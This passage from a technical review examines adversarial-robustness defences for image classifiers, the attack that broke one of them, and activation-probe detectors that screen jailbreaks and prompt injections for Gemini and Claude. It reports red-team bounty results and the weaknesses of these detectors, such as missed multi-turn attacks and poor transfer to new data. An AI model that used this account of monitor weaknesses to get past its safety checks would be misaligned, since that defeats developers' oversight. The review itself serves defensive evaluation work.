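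| V1 model with a small network (Su and Kempe) | CIFAR-10 | 58.7% | 8/255 | PGD, 10 averaged gradients | 9.5% |
| Scattering transform with noise (Su and Kempe) | CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 8/255 | PGD, 10 averaged gradients | 24.8% |
| Adversarial training, small network (Su and Kempe) | CIFAR-10 | 58.1% | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 26.2% |
| Sparse, noisy encoder (Bakiskan and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 8/255 | Transfer from a copy, 40 averaged gradients | 39.5% |
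| Adversarial training, ResNet-32 (Bakiskan and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 79.4% | 8/255 | PGD, 100 steps and 50 restarts | 42.1% |
| Retinal fixations (Reddy and colleagues) | ImageNet and smaller sets | 62.9% on ImageNet | Up to 0.02 | PGD, up to 20 steps | 0–30 points above the better baseline |
| R-Blur (Shah and Raj) | CIFAR-10, ImageNet, Ecoset | Most of an ordinary ResNet's | Several | Auto-PGD, 25 to 100 steps | 12–25 points above an ordinary ResNet, corruptions included |
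| V1 filters with primate statistics (Barbulescu and colleagues) | Tiny ImageNet | Below an ordinary ResNet18's | None | None | Not measured |
| Retinal and V1 models (Piper and colleagues) | Tiny ImageNet | 55.7% | None | None | Not measured |

VOneNet's 51.1 per cent and the V1 model's 9.5 per cent come from different datasets, classifiers and bounds, so the bound may not explain the whole difference. The encoder's lead over the scattering transform is also hard to interpret, because the encoder was paired with a much larger classifier. Adversarial training also scored 16 points higher with the larger classifier. The fairest comparisons are therefore between defences in the same study. In both studies that used CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255, the best biologically inspired or wavelet-based design came within 3 points of adversarial training. Both designs are random, and only their designers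 had attacked them.

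## Can many resolutions and internal layers be combined into a robust defence?

The defences modelled on the eye and V1 change what enters a network, while detectors such as SafetyNet read the activations inside it. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) combined the two ideas in one classifier. It receives noisy copies of an image at four resolutions, makes a separate prediction from each of many internal layers, and combines the predictions with a voting rule called CrossMax. Without any adversarial training, it appeared to do about as well as the best adversarially trained networks. Within months, other researchers tested it with an attack designed specifically against it.

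### Noisy copies at four resolutions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan estimate that even the eye's smallest microsaccades shift the image on the retina by more than the size of the finest detail the eye can resolve. People therefore recognise objects from a stream of slightly different images, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest makes human vision more robust.

To imitate this, they copy each 32-by-32 CIFAR picture at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, enlarge the smaller copies to full size, and stack all four into one input with 12 colour channels. Each copy gets random noise, a shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. They take a ResNet152 classifier pretrained on ImageNet, replace its first and last layers, and train it further on the stacked pictures.

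Like the blurring in R-Blur, shrinking a picture averages out a perturbation with random signs but lets through one that shifts neighbouring pixels in the same direction. Even a full eight-level shift in a coarse copy is less than a third of the noise's standard deviation, which is at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the attacker can shift many pixels at once.

### Predictions from internal layers

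To see what an attack does inside the network, Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations of each layer. They then attacked the network's final classification within the usual bound of 8/255. The attack changed the probes' predictions at the last few layers, but accuracy at the earlier layers fell only slightly. For example, if the attack made the network classify a picture of a dog as a car, the probes at most layers still classified it as a dog.

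Attacks aimed at an early or middle layer similarly fooled that layer and its neighbours but had little effect on the rest of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan concluded that the layers could be checked against one another to detect an attack, or combined so that the others outvote the fooled layers.

In these experiments, the attacker ignored the layers being measured. Detectors have often done well against Type I attacks, which likewise ignore the detector. But an attacker who knows about the probes can include all of them in the loss.

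### How CrossMax combines the layers

The usual way to combine predictions is to average the logits, but a single layer with a very high logit can then decide the result. CrossMax limits the influence of any one layer. The idea comes from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidders gain nothing by exaggerating.

Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a dog, and three layers give these logits:

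| Layer | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Late | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Average | 0.7 | 3 | 4.7 |

The average gives "car", because of the late layer alone. CrossMax works as follows:

1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits. The rows become (−1, 0, −3), (−4, 0, −2) and (−12, −10, 0).
2. Find the highest remaining value for each class, which is −1 for cat and 0 for dog and car. Subtract it from that class's column. The rows are now (0, 0, −3), (−3, 0, −2) and (−11, −10, 0).
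3. Take the median for each class, which gives −3 for cat, 0 for dog and −2 for car. The answer is "dog".

Raising the late layer's logit for "car" from 12 to 100 would not change this result. To change it, the attacker has to alter a second layer's logits too, for example by raising the middle layer's logit for "car" above 4.

A plain median would also have given "dog" here, so the example doesn't show why the subtractions are needed. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the effect of the subtractions on ten separately trained ResNet18 networks. At a bound of 4/255, robust accuracy was 4 per cent with no subtraction, 22 per cent with both, and zero when both were done in the reverse order.

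When the votes come from the layers of one network, CrossMax takes the second- or third-highest value for each class instead of the median, since early layers are less accurate. This makes gradient attacks harder, because after the two subtractions each layer's score for the class it ranks first is exactly zero. Suppose 40 of 54 layers rank "dog" first, 14 rank "car" first, and CrossMax takes the third-highest value. Both classes then score zero, and each score stays at zero until fewer than three layers rank that class first. Small changes to the picture alter neither score, so the gradient gives no information about the two leading classes.

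Where the scores have a gradient, it comes mainly from the layer that supplies the selected value. That layer can change when the image changes or the network draws new noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan present this as a strength because it keeps changing the attacker's target. These changes also make the gradient unreliable, much as changing neighbours did for detectors based on local intrinsic dimensionality.

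### The claimed robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their networks at 8/255 with the version of AutoAttack for random defences. "Checkpoints" in the table are copies of one network saved after each of its last three rounds of training. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under attack.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Four noisy resolutions only | 89.2 / 41.4 | 65.7 / 25.0 |
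| With CrossMax over layers | 87.1 / 53.1 | 65.7 / 46.3 |
| With CrossMax over three checkpoints | 91.1 / 68.0 | 66.6 / 47.7 |
| CrossMax over three networks that each use CrossMax over layers | 90.2 / 71.9 | 67.7 / 48.2 |
| Best adversarially trained network they cite | – / 73.7 | – / 42.7 |

On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the best version beat the leading adversarially trained network by more than 5 points. Light adversarial training raised the best version's robust accuracy to 78.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 51.3 per cent on CIFAR-100.

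The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images, so 71.9 per cent has a margin of about 8 points either way. They also seem to be the more favourable of two counts. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe robust accuracy as accuracy when the attacked images go back into the network, which would then draw new noise. They also report lower accuracies for AutoAttack's two component attacks. For the best CIFAR-100 version, the lower of these is 37.3 per cent, below the adversarially trained network's 42.7.

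The gain from combining checkpoints also deserved suspicion. Three copies of a network from the end of the same training run are nearly identical, and adversarial examples usually transfer even between networks trained separately. Yet combining the copies with CrossMax raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.4 to 68.0 per cent, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan found somewhat surprising. The attack may have been less effective at finding adversarial examples for CrossMax than for the single network.

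The researchers checked for gradient masking by replacing the last step of CrossMax with a plain average in a CIFAR-100 network with light adversarial training. Robust accuracy fell from 57.8 to 39.1 per cent, and they argued that masking would have caused a larger drop. But both versions kept the random noise, and neither was tested against an attack designed for that version.

Another pair of results from the same check shows how imprecise the measurements were. If the last step is an average, subtracting each layer's highest logit lowers every class's score by the same amount, so it cannot change the network's answer or the gradient of the usual loss. Yet robust accuracy was 40.6 per cent without this subtraction and 48.4 per cent with it, so the difference must come from chance in the test.

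### Perturbations that people can recognise

Perturbations against ordinary networks usually look like noise, but those against this defence were often meaningful to people. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan pushed a picture of a pear towards "apple", the attack added an edge that divided the pear into two apples. Another attack turned a cloud into a snowy mountain, and attacks that started from a plain grey square produced recognisable objects. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the general hypothesis that a model is robust if people can typically make sense of the attacks on it.

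This is some evidence against gradient masking, because a useless gradient would be unlikely to produce an apple, but it doesn't rule masking out. The pear's pixels could change by up to 128 levels, 16 times the standard bound. Following a gradient for hundreds of large steps can produce a recognisable apple and still miss a small change to the pear that flips the label.

The same work also gives reason to doubt the hypothesis. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked ordinary pretrained classifiers, building each perturbation as a sum of patterns at many resolutions and adding noise and random shifts during the search. These attacks also produced recognisable objects, even though ordinary classifiers are not robust. The same method turned CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, into an image generator.

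The way an attacker builds a perturbation can be enough to make it recognisable. In the new defence, the gradient reaches the picture through four copies of different sizes, so it is automatically a sum of coarse and fine patterns. Because the recognisable apples may come from this input format, they are weak evidence of robustness.

### A unit test for attacks

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a way to test the attack itself. They alter the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it. Programmers call a small check of this kind a unit test. For each test image, it works like this:

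1. Make many slightly altered copies of the image, some well inside the permitted bound and others exactly at its edge.
2. Run all of them through the defended network and record the activations just before the final layer.
3. Train a new final layer to separate the inner copies from the edge copies. Continue only if it separates them perfectly.
4. Attack the resulting two-class network, starting from the original image.

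The original image belongs to the inner class, and every edge copy is within the bound but belongs to the other class. An attack that finds no adversarial example has therefore missed one that exists. The test also includes random changes, to show how hard the planted examples are to find by chance.

Detectors need two versions of the test. In one, the planted example must also pass the detector. In the other, the attacker must find an image that the detector rejects, which exposes attacks that ignore the detector. Both versions would have been useful for SafetyNet, whose designers attacked it using a crude approximation of the detector.

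Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and stronger attacks broke the other two. For one defence, the original attack found the planted example only 4 per cent of the time. According to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, freezing certain layers properly and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 brought this to 100 per cent.

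Failing the test means that the attack cannot support a claim of robustness, though the defence may still be robust. Passing does not guarantee that an evaluation is adequate, since some of the inadequate evaluations passed.

### The adaptive attack

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, applied this test to the original attack on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence. The attack passed only 60 per cent of the time. They also found that the loss changes jaggedly around an image, so the slope at one point is little help in predicting the loss a short distance away. They attributed the masking to the random noise and to the way the defence combines its predictions.

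Zhang and colleagues needed only standard adaptive techniques to attack the defence. They used EoT to handle the noise and BPDA to handle CrossMax, replacing its voting rule with an ordinary average on the backward pass. Every layer then contributed to the gradient, including those CrossMax would have ignored at that moment.

In the corrected version of their evaluation, from February 2025, they give these results for 100 test images at 8/255:

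| Attack | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The accuracies under adaptive attack come from so few images that they have margins of error of 6 or 7 points. Even at the top of that range, the network's robust accuracy is less than half the AutoAttack figure and far below that of the adversarially trained networks in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own comparison.

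AutoAttack had also overstated the robustness of the noisy V1 and wavelet networks. Its fixed settings account for randomness but not for a voting rule whose output is flat in places, so this defence could rival the scores of the best networks on RobustBench while being far less robust.

### The error in the first version

The first version of the evaluation, from November 2024, incorrectly reported robust accuracy close to zero. While trying to reproduce the attack, Fort found that its perturbations were much larger than allowed, as he explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025).

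The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Within a round, it correctly limited each pixel's change to eight levels. But each new round started from the previous round's output and measured the limit from there, so the changes accumulated:

$$\|x^{(n)} - x\|_\infty \;\le\; n\,\varepsilon .$$

When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 8 levels after one round, 15.8 after two, 23.6 after three and 30.5 after four. After twenty rounds the change could reach 160 levels, and one image he shows had visibly changed, by 83 levels. Measuring every round's changes from the original image $x$ fixes this.

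Fort identified the problem before the December 2024 NeurIPS conference. Jie Zhang, the first author, confirmed it by email on 10 December, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later. The corrected evaluation explains the mistake and credits Fort with finding it.

The unit test would not have caught this error, because it is designed to expose attacks that are too weak, and an attack that exceeds the bound finds the planted examples more easily. Comparing each finished image with the original would have revealed the error. An evaluation needs both checks to avoid overstating or understating a defence's robustness.

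### What remained in dispute

Fort maintained that the defence is still meaningfully robust. He pointed out that the evaluators had attacked a quick public demonstration rather than a stronger version that used all 54 layers of the ResNet152. Under his own properly bounded attacks, the stronger version kept more than 20 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100. He called this figure preliminary and published it in January, before the corrected evaluation appeared.

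Zhang and colleagues kept their conclusion that the defence is not robust. They did not test the combination of three networks that produced the headline figures, so their result does not show exactly how far those figures would fall.

The two sides' measurements differ less than their conclusions. Given its margin of error, the 13.6 per cent measured on a weaker model is compatible with Fort's figure of a little over 20 per cent on a stronger one. Fort's figure is also well below the 46.3 per cent that he and Lakshminarayanan had published for a single network with CrossMax over its layers, unless the true value was far above 20. By either measurement, AutoAttack had greatly overstated the protection.

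Fort also questions what should count as a successful attack. He showed a lecture audience two pictures, altered within the bound, that had fooled the network. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly agreed with the network that the altered picture of a house showed a road and the altered picture of the sea showed a mountain. Fort argues that if the perturbation changes what people see, the network has not made a mistake that a person would avoid.

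This could matter for CIFAR pictures, which are so small that people find some of them ambiguous to begin with. But two pictures chosen by the speaker cannot show how often it happens, and a short list of answers makes agreement more likely. Experiments on human vision have used unaltered pictures or flipped perturbations as controls, and the same controls could be used here with every image that fools the network. Counting the images that also mislead people would show how much of the gap between 48 and 14 per cent, if any, they account for.

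Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented the defence as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. A July 2026 copy of ML Anthology's list of Fort's publications, *Fort, Stanislav*, includes that version and no later one. Other researchers have rebuilt the network and shared it on Hugging Face, a site for publishing models. They report that taking the second- or third-highest value in CrossMax changes results by only 1 or 2 per cent. This helps anyone reproducing the design, but it does not test the strongest version against a properly bounded adaptive attack.

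## Can internal activations reveal adversarial prompts to language models?

Some AI companies now screen requests to their language models with detectors that use the models' internal activations to detect adversarial prompts. These are texts written to make a model do something its developer trained it not to do, such as explain how to make a weapon. An adversarial prompt from the user is usually called a jailbreak. If an attacker hides the text in a document or web page that the model reads for someone else, it is a prompt injection.

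### How an adversarial prompt differs from an altered image

An image attacker usually starts from a picture with a known label and may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can replace one token with another but cannot change a token by a small amount such as 8/255. There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts. Adding "not" to a sentence changes one token and reverses the meaning, while translating it changes nearly every token and keeps the meaning. Without an agreed distance, researchers cannot set a bound on the attacker's changes or measure robust accuracy within it.

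Whether a request is harmful is also a matter of judgement. Someone who asks about a weakness in a program may want to exploit it or may have to repair it. *Position* (2025) argues that research on attacks against language models is making no progress, and calls the new problems less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate than the old ones. A detector's task is simpler in one respect, however, because refusing a harmful request is the right answer, whereas rejecting an altered picture of a cat still leaves the system without the right label.

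### From activations to a score

The usual detector is a linear probe, the same tool that Fort and Lakshminarayanan used to read an image network's layers. If $h_t$ is the list of activations when the model processes token $t$, the probe computes

$$z_t = w^\top h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}},$$

where $p_t$ is the estimated probability that the text is harmful. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from harmful and harmless examples, and leaves the language model unchanged. A score $z_t$ of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. Unlike SafetyNet, which quantised the activations, a linear probe uses them at full precision and has an ordinary gradient.

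Probes add little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of the openly available model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with four billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

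The system then has to combine the scores of all the tokens into one decision. An average can hide a short harmful passage. If 50 tokens score 4 and the other 99,950 score −1, the average is −0.9975. Taking the highest score avoids this, but a single odd token can then cause a false alarm, and a longer text has more of them. A moving average is a compromise:

$$m_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}, \qquad m_0 = 0.$$

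With $\alpha = 0.5$, a text with scores −2, −2, 6, −2 has a peak of 2.25. If the 6 occurs three times in a row, the peak is 5.06, so a threshold of 4 would flag only the second text.

Training has a related difficulty, because each label applies to a whole conversation, and a conversation labelled harmful may have a harmless opening. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's loss in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t/\tau}$, where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. At $\tau = 1$, a position that scores 4 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −2. A low score on a harmless opening therefore adds little to the loss, while a confident false alarm adds a lot. Removing either the averaging or the weighting made attacks succeed more often.

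### Setting a threshold and adding a second classifier

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. The researchers, who work at Gemini's developer, Google DeepMind, chose the threshold by minimising a weighted error and published results for two sets of weights. A false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as a missed attack in the first set and 50 times as much in the second.

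| Weight of a false alarm | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 91.4% |
| 50 | 0.21% | 83.3% |

Suppose a service receives 100,000 ordinary prompts and 100 attacks. The first setting catches 91 attacks and flags 700 harmless prompts. The second catches 83 and flags 210. Most flagged prompts are harmless either way, as usual when attacks are rare. (The two settings may also reflect different training runs, because the same error determined which of 100 runs Kramár and colleagues kept.)

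A cascade sends the prompts that the probe flags to a larger classifier, so that fewer false alarms lead to rejection. If the larger classifier clears 95 per cent of the 700 harmless prompts and stops 95 per cent of the 91 attacks, the system rejects 35 harmless prompts and 86 attacks. The larger classifier processes less than 1 per cent of the traffic. This calculation assumes that attacks flagged by the probe are no harder than others for the larger classifier to detect. The larger classifier never receives the nine attacks that the probe missed, so designers usually set the probe's threshold low.

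Kramár and colleagues' cascade accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, rejects it if the score is above an upper threshold, and passes prompts with scores in between to a language model.

### Results on Gemini

The probes read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues trained them on 3,175 examples, none of them very long, and tested them on different kinds of data. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them computer code. The table compares two linear probes with the probe they selected for further tests, which computes a weighted average over every ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. The last column shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash itself did when asked to judge each prompt. All figures are percentage error rates.

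| Test set | Linear, average | Linear, moving average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless, but flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 13.55 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| Short cybersecurity questions | 11.41 | 16.78 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Long conversations on cybersecurity | 8.20 | 75.41 | 11.48 | 19.67 |
| **Attacks, but missed** | | | | |
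| Short attacks | 13.69 | 11.37 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Attacks in long prompts | 99.13 | 1.73 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.32 | 5.41 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.95 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Automatically generated jailbreaks | 47.56 | 14.15 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts. The moving-average probe caught most of them but flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about cybersecurity. The selected probe avoided both problems, although it still missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns. Training another type of probe directly on long prompts also solved the length problem, but took 22 times the resources.

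Flash had a slightly lower overall weighted error than the selected probe (2.04 against 2.64 per cent), but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. A cascade, in which the probe passed some prompts to Flash, had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The cascade did best when the probe passed on about 8 per cent of prompts. The margins of error overlap for most of these comparisons, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

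The study used no human red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it). Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the jailbreaks in the last row, and another model checked that they led to harmful replies. Kramár and colleagues call this adaptive red teaming, but each prompt in the final version came from a single attempt, without feedback on whether the probe had caught it. This makes the test weaker than one in which the attacker adapts to the probe, yet the selected probe still missed 42 per cent of the jailbreaks. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in its public Gemini services.

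### Results on Claude

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began with classifiers that read only text. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to check prompts and another to check replies for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, red-teamers found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the great majority of harmful questions in a field. However, the prototype they attacked refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7 per cent. It was tested on automated attacks instead, and stopped about 95 per cent of them.

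Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a probe. In their final system, a linear probe monitors every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a smaller Claude model, trained as a classifier, reads the request and the reply together. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

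If the probe gives 1 and the classifier −3, the result is −0.8, so a confident classifier can overrule a mildly suspicious probe.

The system ran on real traffic throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of queries to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal, or one in 110 of those that reached the second stage. The 0.05 per cent includes any real attacks, so the false-rejection rate is probably a little lower. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a system protecting the larger Claude Opus 4 adds about 1 per cent to the computation required.

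Combining the probe with a classifier also seems to improve detection. On about 7,000 recorded attempts to get weapons information, an earlier probe missed about 1.4 per cent when set to refuse 0.1 per cent of ordinary chats. It nearly matched a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two together did better than either alone because they made different mistakes. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did. The attempts came from earlier red-teaming, so nobody had designed them to get past this probe.

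To find new attacks, Anthropic offered up to $35,000 to anyone who could get a protected model to give detailed answers to eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single strategy got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Traffic refused |
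|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attack, the final system showed one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. A single success is too few to support Cunningham and colleagues' claim that it is the most robust of the four systems. At the success rate found for the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one success about half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would do so about 12 per cent of the time. The reduction in computation is much clearer than any gain in robustness. The final system's refusal rate is slightly higher than that of the two systems before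 it.

Sharma and colleagues told their red-teamers how the system was built. Cunningham and colleagues largely followed the same procedure but do not state whether participants knew about the probe. Participants could send prompts and read replies, but had no access to the model's activations. Outside the programme, experts using substantial effort and automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the cascade that had no probe. Finding none in a reward programme is therefore limited evidence that none exist.

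### Performance on unfamiliar data

Probes often do well on the kind of data they were trained on and much worse elsewhere. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for malicious prompts and found that they were more than 98 per cent accurate on data similar to their training data. Their accuracy fell by between 15 and 99 percentage points on other datasets, which suggests that they had learned superficial patterns. The same method can also give different results on different datasets. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained small neural networks on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Their F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision, was 99 per cent on one collection of harmful prompts but 83 and 84 per cent on two others.

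McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, had more success with unfamiliar data. Their probes on Llama-3.3-70B detect conversations where a mistake could do serious harm, whether or not anyone is attacking the model. They trained the probes on artificial examples and tested them on six other datasets, where the average area under the ROC curve was above 0.91. But at a false-rejection rate of 1 per cent, the best probe caught only 43 per cent of the serious cases, compared with 55 per cent for the best language model used as a monitor. They recommend the probe as a first filter because it used about a millionth of the computation of the larger monitors.

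They also found a clear case of the probe relying on a superficial pattern. It flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency".

A stricter test is to train a probe on all but one dataset and measure its performance on the one left out. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) did this with 13 datasets and three families of open models. They added a short instruction after the user's text, asking the model to classify the request, and read the activations at that point. This improved the probes' performance with very little extra computation, but the best instruction and the size of the gain depended on the model and the type of probe.

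### Which lessons carry over from images

Prompt detectors, like image detectors, need to be tested on unfamiliar attacks. Metzen and colleagues' image detector also lost much of its accuracy on an attack it had not been trained on. Detection rates likewise mean little without a false-rejection rate, as McKenzie and colleagues' 43 per cent shows. The evidence on adaptive attackers is again unfavourable. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce such attackers' success, and McKenzie and colleagues advise against relying on a single probe for critical decisions.

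The tools for comparing image defences mostly do not carry over to language models. Robust accuracy, AutoAttack and Tramèr's check on detectors all require a measure of distance between inputs. Red-teaming instead counts successes per thousand attempts, which depends on the attackers' skill, the reward and the questions. The count can also reflect flaws in the grading. Sharma and colleagues concluded that their most successful red-teamers had mostly exploited the scoring rules rather than the classifiers.

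Researchers usually test an image defence against an attacker with full access to the network, while a user of Claude or Gemini sees only the replies. This limited access makes an attack harder, and the company can keep changing the detector. Open models are much less protected because anyone can read their activations. Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. Sabour and colleagues did manipulate an image network's activations, which is a reason to be cautious about that claim. However, they had the network's gradients and could adjust pixels continuously, so their result does not show how hard it would be to do the same with text.
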